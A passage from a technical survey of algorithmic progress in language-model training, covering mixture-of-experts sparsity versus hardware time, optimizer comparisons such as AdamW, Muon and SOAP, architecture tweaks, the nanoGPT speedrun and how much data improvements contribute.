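Developers limit the number of experts because each added expert saves fewer FLOPs than the last but still has to be stored. Lowering the activation ratio from 3.1% to 0.8% with the same active experts means storing almost four times as many expert parameters, but in Tian and colleagues' formula it raises the gain at 10²² FLOPs only from 7.2× to 11×. Even with unlimited experts, the gain would level off at about 14×.

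Dividing a layer into many very small experts enlarges the router, which needs a set of parameters for each one. Krajewski and colleagues saw performance decline in a small model with 4,096 experts per layer. At a width of 256, the router in each layer had about 1.05 million parameters, twice as many as the experts active for a token had. Uneven routing is a further problem for small experts. Tian and colleagues found that when the router balanced its experts poorly, the best design had fewer, larger ones.

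The main limit in practice may be training time on real hardware, because mixture-of-experts models have delays that a FLOP count leaves out. A large model keeps its experts on many chips, so tokens must travel to the chips that hold their chosen experts, and the results must travel back. Each expert also receives only a small batch of tokens, and chips are less efficient at small matrix multiplications than at large ones.

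In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Amazon researchers Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) measured how much these delays matter. They trained about 150 models with up to 79 billion total parameters, using a design based on the large Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They fitted a scaling law to the results and combined it with estimates of how fast each design would run on a given group of chips.

Measured by FLOPs alone, the best model was always the sparsest one in the tested range, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive. But on 512 chips, that design took an estimated 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse one, which would reduce a 7× saving in FLOPs to about 4× in time. With running time included, the best designs across a range of cluster sizes and training periods left between 91.5% and 96.3% of their parameters inactive, with no steady trend toward greater sparsity as budgets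 grew.

In one example, a developer has 256 chips for 20 days. The model predicted to perform best has 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion, and it runs the chips at only 12% of their theoretical speed. A less sparse model would complete 58% more FLOPs in the same 20 days but finish with a higher loss. Having more parameters is therefore worth some slowdown in computation, but only up to a point.

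Sarkar and colleagues also trained four larger models to test their predictions. Two of them ranked differently depending on whether the team measured FLOPs or hardware time. The smaller one, with 5.6 billion active parameters and finer experts, had the lower loss for a given number of FLOPs for most of the run. The other had 8.5 billion active parameters and used the chips more efficiently, so it had the lower loss for a given amount of hardware time. The differences were small by the end. The team used a fairly basic training system, and finer experts could be worthwhile with one that overlapped communication with computation.

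## Optimizers

The optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters, affects how many tokens the model needs for training, while architecture largely determines how much arithmetic it performs for each token. If a new optimizer brings the same model to the same loss with half as many tokens, D halves in C ≈ 6ND and the compute-equivalent gain is 2×. Inventors of optimizers have often claimed gains of about that size over AdamW, the standard choice for language models. In better-controlled comparisons, the gain is mostly 1.1× to 1.4×.

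### SGD and AdamW

After each batch of tokens, the backward pass calculates a gradient g for every parameter w, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses the gradient directly:

w(new) = w − η·g

Stochastic gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by a distance proportional to the gradient g. The learning rate η sets the scale. Because a batch is only a small sample of the text, its gradient is noisy, so developers usually replace g with momentum, a running average of recent gradients.

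SGD uses the same η for every parameter, even though some gradients are far larger than others. Adam corrects for this by keeping two running averages, one of the gradients and one of their squares:

m(new) = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v(new) = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w(new) = w − η·m/(√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much weight the averages give to past gradients, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. In effect, Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients. Suppose one parameter's gradient is steadily 1 and another's is steadily 0.001. SGD moves the first parameter 1,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about η. If a parameter's gradients keep changing sign, m stays near zero and Adam barely moves the parameter.

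AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which subtracts a further η·λ·w at each step and so pulls every parameter slightly toward zero.

### Adam against SGD

Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and found that SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW. Adam and AdamW performed almost identically. When they repeated their scaling experiment with SGD, the exponent was nearly the same as with AdamW, so the gain appears not to depend on scale. The SGD runs were less stable, and the team found it nearly impossible to scale them with more than 128 passages per batch.

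Even the 1.67× gap can disappear when batches are small. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on 1.3 billion tokens with each optimizer, tuning the learning rate and momentum. SGD matched Adam with 64 passages of 512 tokens per batch but was far behind with 1,024 passages. In longer runs with very small batches, SGD outperformed Adam, even at a billion parameters.

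Gundlach and colleagues used even smaller batches, about 8,000 tokens, and followed the recommended settings for SGD, but the gap remained. Training length may explain the difference. Their model trained for at most about 9,000 steps, compared with about 40,000 for the small-batch runs on 1.3 billion tokens. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD catches up as training continues.

Larger batches give less noisy gradients, which let Adam make more progress per step, up to a point. SGD makes hardly any more progress per step, so with a fixed number of tokens it does worse as batches grow. This matters because developers use large batches to keep many chips busy at once. The billion-parameter SGD run used about 16,000 tokens per batch. At that size, training on 3 trillion tokens would take about 180 million sequential steps. With batches of 25 million tokens, which NVIDIA's researchers use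 in runs described below, it takes 120,000.

Adam's practical value therefore comes mostly from shortening training. The 1.67× figure applies to small batches and probably understates Adam's advantage over SGD in an ordinary large run. The gain may also depend more on scale than the matching exponents suggest, because developers increase the batch size as their budgets grow.

Researchers still disagree about why Adam does better than SGD. One explanation is that SGD learns rare words too slowly, because their parameters seldom receive a useful gradient. But *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports that Adam keeps its advantage on genetic sequences, whose small vocabulary is used almost evenly. Uneven word frequencies may therefore add to Adam's advantage, but they are not necessary for it.

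### Muon and SOAP

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, although most of a transformer's parameters belong to matrices and work together. Muon and SOAP use that structure.

The momentum for a whole matrix of parameters is itself a matrix, M. A standard decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ, splits it into independent patterns of change, with the strength of each pattern listed in Σ. A few patterns are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon discards the strengths:

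W(new) = W − η·UVᵀ

Every pattern then changes the matrix W by the same amount, so weak patterns are no longer drowned out by strong ones.

Calculating the decomposition exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with repeated matrix multiplications. It scales M down to get a starting matrix X, then applies this rule, usually five times:

X(new) = aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each round changes a strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. With the common choice of a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 all end up at about 0.7 after five rounds. The strengths only need to be roughly equal to each other, since the learning rate can make up for a common factor. Muon usually handles only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW updates the rest, including the table that turns tokens into numbers.

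SOAP keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the matrix of gradients. These averages record which rows and columns tend to change together. Their eigenvectors, Q₁ and Q₂, define a new set of coordinates in which the changes are closer to independent. SOAP runs Adam there and converts the result back:

W(new) = W − η·Q₁·Adam(Q₁ᵀGQ₂)·Q₂ᵀ

Muon and SOAP both descend from an earlier optimizer, Shampoo. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) shows that Shampoo's update becomes exactly UVᵀ if it uses only the current gradient instead of running averages.

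### Weak baselines

Papers have claimed speedups over AdamW of 1.4× for SOAP and 2× for Muon and several other optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) tested whether such claims hold when every optimizer is tuned equally carefully.

They first examined the AdamW baseline, which many optimizer papers had trained with settings taken from GPT-3, including a learning rate of 0.0006. For a model of about 100 million parameters, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. In one of the team's small setups, the best learning rate was 0.008, or 13 times the GPT-3 value. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also be unfair, because the best values differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that saves memory by keeping only one running average.

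The main experiment compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of text ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. Tuning had three phases:

- In six setups with models of up to about 500 million parameters, the team varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped. For AdamW this covered eight settings, including the batch size.
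- In six more setups, they tuned only the settings whose best values had changed with model size or data.
- For the largest models, they predicted those settings from a formula fitted to the first 12 setups.

They measured speedup in tokens. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data, then used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss.

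The best optimizers, all of them matrix-based, achieved a 1.4× speedup over AdamW at 130 million parameters and about 1.3× at 300 and 520 million, well short of 2×. Optimizers that adjust parameters one at a time stayed below 1.2× on average. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1×, no better than that of a minor variant of AdamW. Muon averaged 67.0% on ten language tests, compared with 67.2% for AdamW. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

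The matrix-based optimizers' advantage shrank in larger models but, for a given model size, increased with the number of training tokens. SOAP overtook Muon when the training data reached eight to sixteen times the Chinchilla amount.

### Does the gain really shrink with scale?

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attribute the shrinking gain to settings that were wrong for the larger models. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then used rules to adjust the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They scaled the learning rate using a theory called μP, which keeps each layer's output changing by about the same amount per step regardless of the layer's width. They made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo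 were all about 1.4× as efficient as AdamW at every size.

The weight decay rule matters because the best learning rate changes differently for AdamW and Muon as models get wider. Both optimizers shrink each parameter by a fraction η·λ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, and the best fraction falls as the layers get wider. AdamW's best learning rate also falls with width, so a constant λ happens to give about the right fraction. Muon's best learning rate for the network's internal matrices stays about the same, so a constant λ shrinks the parameters of a large model too much. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay in the way that suits AdamW, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1×.

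That is very close to Wen and colleagues' result, which a gap in their tuning could explain. As models grew, they adjusted only Muon's learning rate and kept its weight decay the same. They checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW.

Three of the four researchers behind the original benchmark have since reached a similar diagnosis. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) report in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that the gains shrink when weight decay is constant. Their alternative, Hyperball, fixes the overall size of each matrix and of each update. In a post about the method, they report that it gives speedups of 20–30% over weight decay and preserves the advantage of optimizers such as Muon across scales.

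So the fall to 1.1× is probably due more to Muon's settings than to a limit of the method. The evidence for a steady 1.4× is still limited, because Qiu and colleagues tested models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters and used only 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Wen and colleagues measured 1.1× at 160 tokens per parameter.

### Larger models and batches

Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, tested Muon and SOAP in much larger runs. They trained one mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active, on 3 trillion tokens, and another with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active, on 1 trillion tokens. Each run took about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, more than 30 times as much as Wen and colleagues' largest run.

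At the normal batch size of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the 30-billion-parameter model. As batches grew, AdamW became unstable and less efficient, while Muon and SOAP remained usable at up to 100 million tokens per batch. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon had a lower loss with batches of 50 million tokens than AdamW had with 25 million. Their test scores were mixed:

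| Test | Muon, 50 million tokens per batch | AdamW, 25 million tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.6 |
| Coding, average | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, average | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Common sense, average | 83.3 | 82.7 |

These results count against the prediction that Muon would lose its advantage at around 7 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues report losses and test scores without converting them to a compute-equivalent gain, so the results do not show how much compute Muon saves. The runs on the larger model also differed in more than the optimizer, since the Muon run started with small batches and gradually enlarged them, while the AdamW run used full-sized batches throughout.

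The team also did not tune each optimizer separately. They chose learning rates that made the optimizers' updates equally large on average. Qiu and colleagues consider this method incorrect for scaling Muon. A better learning rate could have improved either optimizer's results.

SOAP also needed changes before it worked at this scale. To save time, the standard version recalculates its coordinates only about every ten steps, and it leaves out the newest gradient. This caused spikes in the loss of a 621-million-parameter model and made training fail at 8 billion parameters. Recalculating at every step with the newest gradient solved the problem but takes more computation.

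### Tokens or time

Researchers usually estimate training compute by counting the arithmetic in the forward and backward passes, but not the arithmetic in the optimizer step. The omission hardly matters for AdamW, but matrix-based optimizers do enough arithmetic in that step that including it can reverse a ranking of optimizers by compute.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW by training language models with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters on a single chip. They tried 23 configurations for each optimizer and repeated the chosen ones five times. After equal amounts of text, Muon had the lower test loss in every pair of runs, by an average of 4.8% on the smaller model and 7.0% on the larger. After equal training time, AdamW had the lower validation loss, by 3.6% on the smaller model and 0.7% on the larger, although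 the 0.7% difference could be chance. Muon's updates took more than half of the training time, compared with about 9% for AdamW's.

That result depends heavily on the batch size, which was only 4,096 tokens. Muon does its matrix multiplications once per step, however many tokens the step covers. With five rounds and a batch of B tokens, they increase the training FLOPs for an n × n matrix by a fraction of about 5n/B. The increase is 47% at a width of 384 and 4,096 tokens, but less than 0.1% at a width of 4,096 and 25 million tokens.

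In practice, the cost is usually between these extremes. For *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026) timed the optimizers on a 760-million-parameter model. The middle column of this table follows from their memory formulas for a square matrix:

| Optimizer | Extra numbers stored per parameter | Time for the same number of steps |
|---|---|---|
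| AdamW | 2 | 1.00× |
| Muon | 1 | 1.15× |
| SOAP | 6 | 2.31× |

With those timings, a 1.4× saving in tokens would make Muon about 1.2× as fast as AdamW, while a 1.1× saving would make it slower. SOAP would be slower in both cases. Better software can reduce the extra time, and Wen and colleagues cite implementations with less than 10% overhead per step.

### After fine-tuning

Developers normally fine-tune a model, training it further on specialized text or instructions, before releasing it. A lower loss after the main training run does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning. For *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million parameters, then fine-tuned them in about 29,000 runs on four datasets. They measured how well each model learned the new material and how much of the old it forgot.

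Muon always gave a lower loss than AdamW before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Muon also gave the better combination of learning and forgetting when there was little training data, but AdamW did better when there was enough. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at 10 for the largest. The crossover varied between datasets, but it consistently came earlier for larger models.

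The team attributes this to Muon's predictions becoming easier to disturb as training data increases. A prediction is harder to disturb when the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong token's score is large relative to how much the wrong scores vary. This ratio was higher for Muon's models at small amounts of data and for AdamW's at large amounts.

If the trend continues, Muon's advantage would disappear after fine-tuning in most commercial models, which developers train on far more than 10 tokens per parameter. No one has run the same test on models that large, but the result suggests that a saving measured in pretraining loss may not carry over to the finished product.

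### The optimizer's share

The LSTM and transformer curves behind Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360× all used AdamW, so the architectural gain does not include a change of optimizer. Including the 1.67× gain over SGD as a separate factor would raise the total to about 5,600×, with the optimizer accounting for 6% of it on a log scale. Muon or SOAP would add another 1% to 4%, but they came into use after 2023, when that account ends.

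The 6% is hard to separate from the transformer's share. Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs used SGD or a related method, RMSProp, instead of Adam. Transformers need Adam much more, at least with large batches, so some of the compute that developers saved by adopting the transformer also depended on Adam.

A poorly tuned baseline can easily produce a false gain as large as the real one. The claimed 2× speedup from an optimizer called Sophia came from a study that tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its software did not fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues calculate that even a 2% error in the loss can change the estimated compute by 40%, which is as much as the best of these optimizers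 appears to save.

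## Smaller changes to the architecture and training recipe

Since 2017, developers have also replaced many smaller parts of the transformer and its training procedure. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of these changes together, training needed only 1.33 times as much compute. But in a public contest that began with a copy of a 2019 model, programmers made training 31 times faster. The contest allowed many more kinds of change, including better tuning, and some of its gains may not carry over to larger models.

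### What developers changed

Layer normalization keeps a network's numbers within a steady range by subtracting the average of a token's list of numbers from each number and dividing by the standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler version, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Developers also began normalizing the input to each layer instead of the sum of its input and output. If x is the token's list and f is an attention or feed-forward layer, the original transformer calculates norm(x + f(x)), while newer ones calculate x + f(norm(x)). In the newer version, x passes through unchanged, which gives the backward pass a direct route to the early layers.

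A feed-forward layer applies an activation function between matrix multiplications. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. SwiGLU multiplies the token's list of numbers by two different matrices and uses one result to scale the other, so it needs an extra matrix.

Attention by itself ignores word order. The original transformer marked each position by adding a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the token's vector. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Position then affects the score between a query and a key only through the distance between them, so it affects tokens 10 and 15 in the same way as tokens 110 and 115.

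In early transformers, the learning rate rose during warmup, then fell in proportion to 1/√(number of steps). In many later ones, it falls along half a cosine wave that ends when training does. Tokenizers also changed from using whole words or single characters to using pieces of words.

### Reverting one change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested these components on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

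| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm after each layer to RMSNorm before it | 1.87× |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Layer normalization to RMSNorm, both before each layer | 1.09× |
| Worst to best of three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

The network was too small for these figures to be a good guide to large models. As with the small LSTMs, about 90% of the parameters are in the table that turns tokens into numbers, so the changes in normalization, activation and position encoding act on the remaining tenth. Training took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs by the 6ND formula, roughly eight million times less than the 2023 budget used in the study's extrapolations. The passages were also only 128 tokens long, and the researchers expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on length.

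They did not test tokenizers, because loss per token can't be compared between tokenizers that split text differently. They cite a finding that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) objects that this figure probably comes from an extreme case, in which a tokenizer built for English has to handle many languages. Byrnes cites a comparison in which GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, and a recent one differed by 0–15% in how compactly they represent text. The earlier move from whole words to pieces of words probably mattered more.

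### The retro transformer

The retro transformer from the LSTM comparison lets us measure the combined effect of these changes. It has layer normalization after each layer, sinusoidal positions, GeLU and the older learning-rate schedule. The modern version reached a loss of 5.3 with 1.33 times less compute, a much smaller gain than the separate gains multiplied together. That figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 times less, so the gain is uncertain by a factor of two even for tiny models.

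The modern and retro exponents are nearly equal, at 0.093 and 0.089, so the researchers conclude that the combined gain hardly depends on scale and that no single change affects the exponent much. The second conclusion is less secure, because one change could raise the exponent while another lowers it.

Even with these two exponents, the gain would grow by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, from 1.33× at 10¹⁵ FLOPs to about 2.7× at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. That is far smaller than the several-hundred-fold gain extrapolated in the same study for the switch from LSTMs.

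The retro transformer still uses AdamW, GPT-2's tokenizer and GeLU, none of which were in the 2017 transformer. The 1.33× figure therefore measures only four changes and leaves out much of what developers learned after 2017.

### Testing at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues class innovations as compute-dependent or compute-independent, according to whether the gain varies with scale. They first estimated gains from published results:

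| Innovation | Estimated gain | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50× | Dependent |
| Mixture-of-experts | 7–11× | Dependent |
| Sparse attention (each token uses only some earlier tokens) | 4.8–7× | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention (explained below) | 1× | Dependent |
| Rotary encoding | 1.7× | Independent |
| Layer normalization | 1.67× | Independent |
| FlashAttention | 1× | Independent |

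Some of these estimates are based on little evidence. The figure for rotary encoding is the size ratio of two models, with 110 million and 65 million parameters, that scored about equally after the same number of steps. The figure for layer normalization comes from an LSTM that needed about 60% as many steps with it as without it.

The team then tested five of the methods with nanoGPT, a simple program for training copies of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 steps. A method's gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps it took to match the baseline's final loss. For methods that never matched it, the team compared how long the baseline and the method took to reach the method's best loss.

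| Method added | Loss, 50 million | Gain | Loss, 110 million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.799 | 1.00× | 3.542 | 1.00× |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67× | 3.535 | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52× | 3.418 | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 3.794 | 1.06× | 3.532 | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | 3.725 | 1.84× | 3.498 | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 3.725 | 1.87× | 3.398 | 1.35× |
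| Last three together | 3.656 | 3.48× | 3.287 | 1.80× |

The supposedly compute-independent methods gave much smaller gains in the larger model, and their combined gain fell by almost half. This may be partly because the training runs were short. A full run at the larger size takes about 600,000 steps, and these runs covered only the early part.

The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, so they must have matched its final loss within 50,000 steps. By the paper's definition, that is a gain of at least 1×, but the paper reports gains below 1× for both. If the reported gains are right, sparse attention only roughly matched the baseline at 110 million parameters, but if the losses are right, it was clearly better, and the evidence that it improves with scale is stronger than the paper claims.

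Rotary encoding is the only change that both groups measured. Its gain was 1.35× to 1.87× in these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.44× and cite an earlier estimate of 1.1× to 1.3×. The two normalization results are not comparable because one group added a normalization step and the other moved it.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The model can use at most 124 million parameters per token, and the training text is fixed. The starting point is a copy of the smallest GPT-2 by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. The early times below come from the contest's record list, as copied in BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*:

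| Date | Main change | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Starting point | 45 |
| June 2024 | Newer architecture, tuned learning rate | 31.4 |
| October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 24.9 |
| October 2024 | More architectural updates | 15.2 |
| October 2024 | Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | 12.0 |
| November 2024 | Extra shortcuts between layers, higher learning rate | 7.2 |

The record time had fallen to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, traced where each idea in all 77 records came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7× faster, adaptations of existing techniques 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6×. On a logarithmic scale, the techniques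 taken directly account for more than half of the speedup.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) sorted the records by type of change and found that architecture, a category that includes changes such as activation functions and shortcuts between layers, contributed most. The split is approximate because Gundlach had the AI model Claude assign each record to one category, and many records combine several changes.

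Almost all of the speedup came from using fewer FLOPs. Gundlach estimates that everything else, such as faster software, contributed about 1.1×. The early records fit this estimate, since training time fell 5.8×, from 45 to 7.8 minutes, while the number of training tokens fell 5.9×, from 10 billion to 1.7 billion.

Still, 1.1× understates the speedup from software work. Three records came mainly from spreading Muon's extra arithmetic across the chips, updating PyTorch and storing intermediate results in 16 bits. Together they cut the time by a factor of 1.33. Other changes presumably slowed the chips down and canceled part of this speedup, as Muon's arithmetic did before contestants spread it out.

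Gundlach estimates that progress at fixed data and model size is about 1.6× a year. He spreads the total gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 because the starting point resembles a 2019 model. Over the contest itself, which took less than two years, the rate is more than 6× a year. The lower figure better reflects progress in the field, since contestants began by catching up on years of published work.

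Gundlach notes that the speedrun rate of 1.6× a year is very close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The agreement means little, because only the experiments' total includes the move from LSTMs to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the total gain is 2.85× based on the experiments and 6.77× at the speedrun rate.

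For *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (2025), Rupesh Srivastava rebuilt the model from standard modern components, without the contest's more exotic tricks. With AdamW, it reached the target in 10 minutes 15 seconds, 4.4 times faster than the starting point. With Muon, it took 6 minutes 7 seconds, although the two versions also differ in a few other details.

That 4.4× is much larger than the 1.33× from the retro transformer, and tuning may explain much of the difference. Srivastava tuned the learning-rate schedule and other settings, while Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both their transformers. Wen and colleagues showed in their optimizer benchmark that a better learning rate alone can make AdamW up to twice as fast at about this model size.

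The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, accepts that some of the methods are unlikely to work at larger scale. An October 2024 version of the code trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233. Karpathy's copy of that GPT-2 had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the code from that date was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the contest's starting point. The two comparisons use different measures of quality, but they suggest that much of the gain survives in a model 12 times as large.

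### Nanochat

Karpathy's later project, nanochat, aims to match the largest GPT-2 as cheaply as possible by any means, including better training text. OpenAI trained the original in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, for about $43,000. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reports beating the original's average score on 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s, which cost $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

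In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without saying how much each contributed. Byrnes offers a split:

| Source | Byrnes's guess | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Software optimizations | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better training text | 8× | 33% |

These numbers are a guess by Byrnes, who did not check the details and reports having no experience training language models. Byrnes chose them to show that 600× could be consistent with slow progress in algorithms. A 5× gain from algorithms over seven years would be only about 1.26× a year.

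The software figure is the easiest to check against other evidence. Gundlach started from the 2019 cost of $43,000 to $50,000, divided it by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for using fewer FLOPs, and compared the result with Karpathy's $672 copy from 2024. The remaining gap of about 2.25× would be the gain from software.

The hardware gain looks too high because this calculation uses an H100 speed that applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern. Ordinary 16-bit training can reach at most half that speed. Correcting for this makes the hardware gain about 5.5×, close to Byrnes's guess, and the software gain about 4×. Gundlach warns that the other inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

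Estimates of the total gain on fixed hardware differ even more. METR notes that Whitfill puts the speedup since 2019 at 707×, including software, while Gundlach estimates a cost reduction of about 75×. But both put the gain in FLOP efficiency at 1.6× to 1.7× a year.

### Gains outside the FLOP count

These small savings understate how much software work matters for large models. Gundlach calls much of it enabling because it lets developers train models that would otherwise be impractical.

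FlashAttention, for example, speeds up attention by moving less data to and from the chip's main memory, which is much slower than doing arithmetic. Ordinary attention stores a score there for every pair of tokens. A passage of 8,192 tokens has 67 million scores, repeated for every layer and every parallel copy of attention. FlashAttention works through the passage in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and never stores all the scores at once. Sanderson and colleagues cite speedups of 2× to 4× for attention and the ability to handle passages about four times as long. In their own tests, FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one, with almost no change in the compute-equivalent gain.

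Other methods save memory on long passages. A transformer runs several copies of attention in parallel, each with its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the copies share one set, so a model with 16 copies stores a sixteenth as many keys and values. In the original test, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training took about as long as before and accuracy fell slightly. Measured in FLOPs, the gain is about 1×, or almost none. Byrnes considers this family of methods very important but could not find a way to quantify its benefit.

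Developers also save time and memory by using less precise numbers. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and chips built for 16-bit arithmetic multiply such numbers faster. Each multiplication still counts as one FLOP. Byrnes points out that such gains are limited, since a number cannot have fewer than one bit and chip utilization cannot exceed 100%.

Much of this work only keeps efficiency from falling as training runs spread over more chips. According to a reader's comment on Byrnes's essay, training ran at 30% of the hardware's theoretical speed for Megatron-LM on a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. Engineers made little progress on this percentage in six years, but they learned to coordinate thousands of times as many chips.

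Small experiments also miss most of the value of stability, because a recipe that would fail in a large model often works in a small one. According to the same comment, the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, added a limit on attention scores to the Muon optimizer and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. With 32 billion parameters active per token, that run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and a failure halfway through could have wasted half of them.

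## Separating model improvements from better training data

A new model usually differs from an older one in both its recipe and its training text, so a higher score does not show which helped. An experiment from September 2026 separated the two effects for 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. But the experiment used small budgets and started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer.

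### Loss and benchmarks give different answers

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on C4, so their figures exclude any gain from better data. They note that loss is hard to compare between datasets. Suppose one developer trains on ordinary web pages and another on textbooks. Probably the first model will predict web pages better and the second will do better on exam questions. The switch to textbooks then looks like a step backward when measured by loss on web pages, but like a large saving in compute when measured by exam scores.

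The models that Ho and colleagues collected had different training data, but all were scored by their loss on Wikipedia and Penn Treebank text. Better data can lower that loss too, and the team says its method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Still, text that helps a model answer science questions may barely change how well it predicts Wikipedia. A commenter in the online discussion *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost* makes this point about the 22,000× total. One of Gundlach's co-authors replies that their team does not claim data explains the part of the total they could not account for.

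Changing the training data can easily affect benchmark scores more than changing the architecture. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites Nvidia's tests of models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Models trained on Nvidia's own dataset averaged 3 and 7 points higher over ten tests than models trained on two other filtered web datasets. Allen-Zhu's change to the transformer, which adds layers that mix information from neighboring tokens, raised a 13-test average by only 0.8 points at the same size. Yet the modified transformer needed about 30% fewer tokens to match the ordinary one on MMLU, a saving that would have been impossible to see if the two had trained on different text.

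### Millidge's argument

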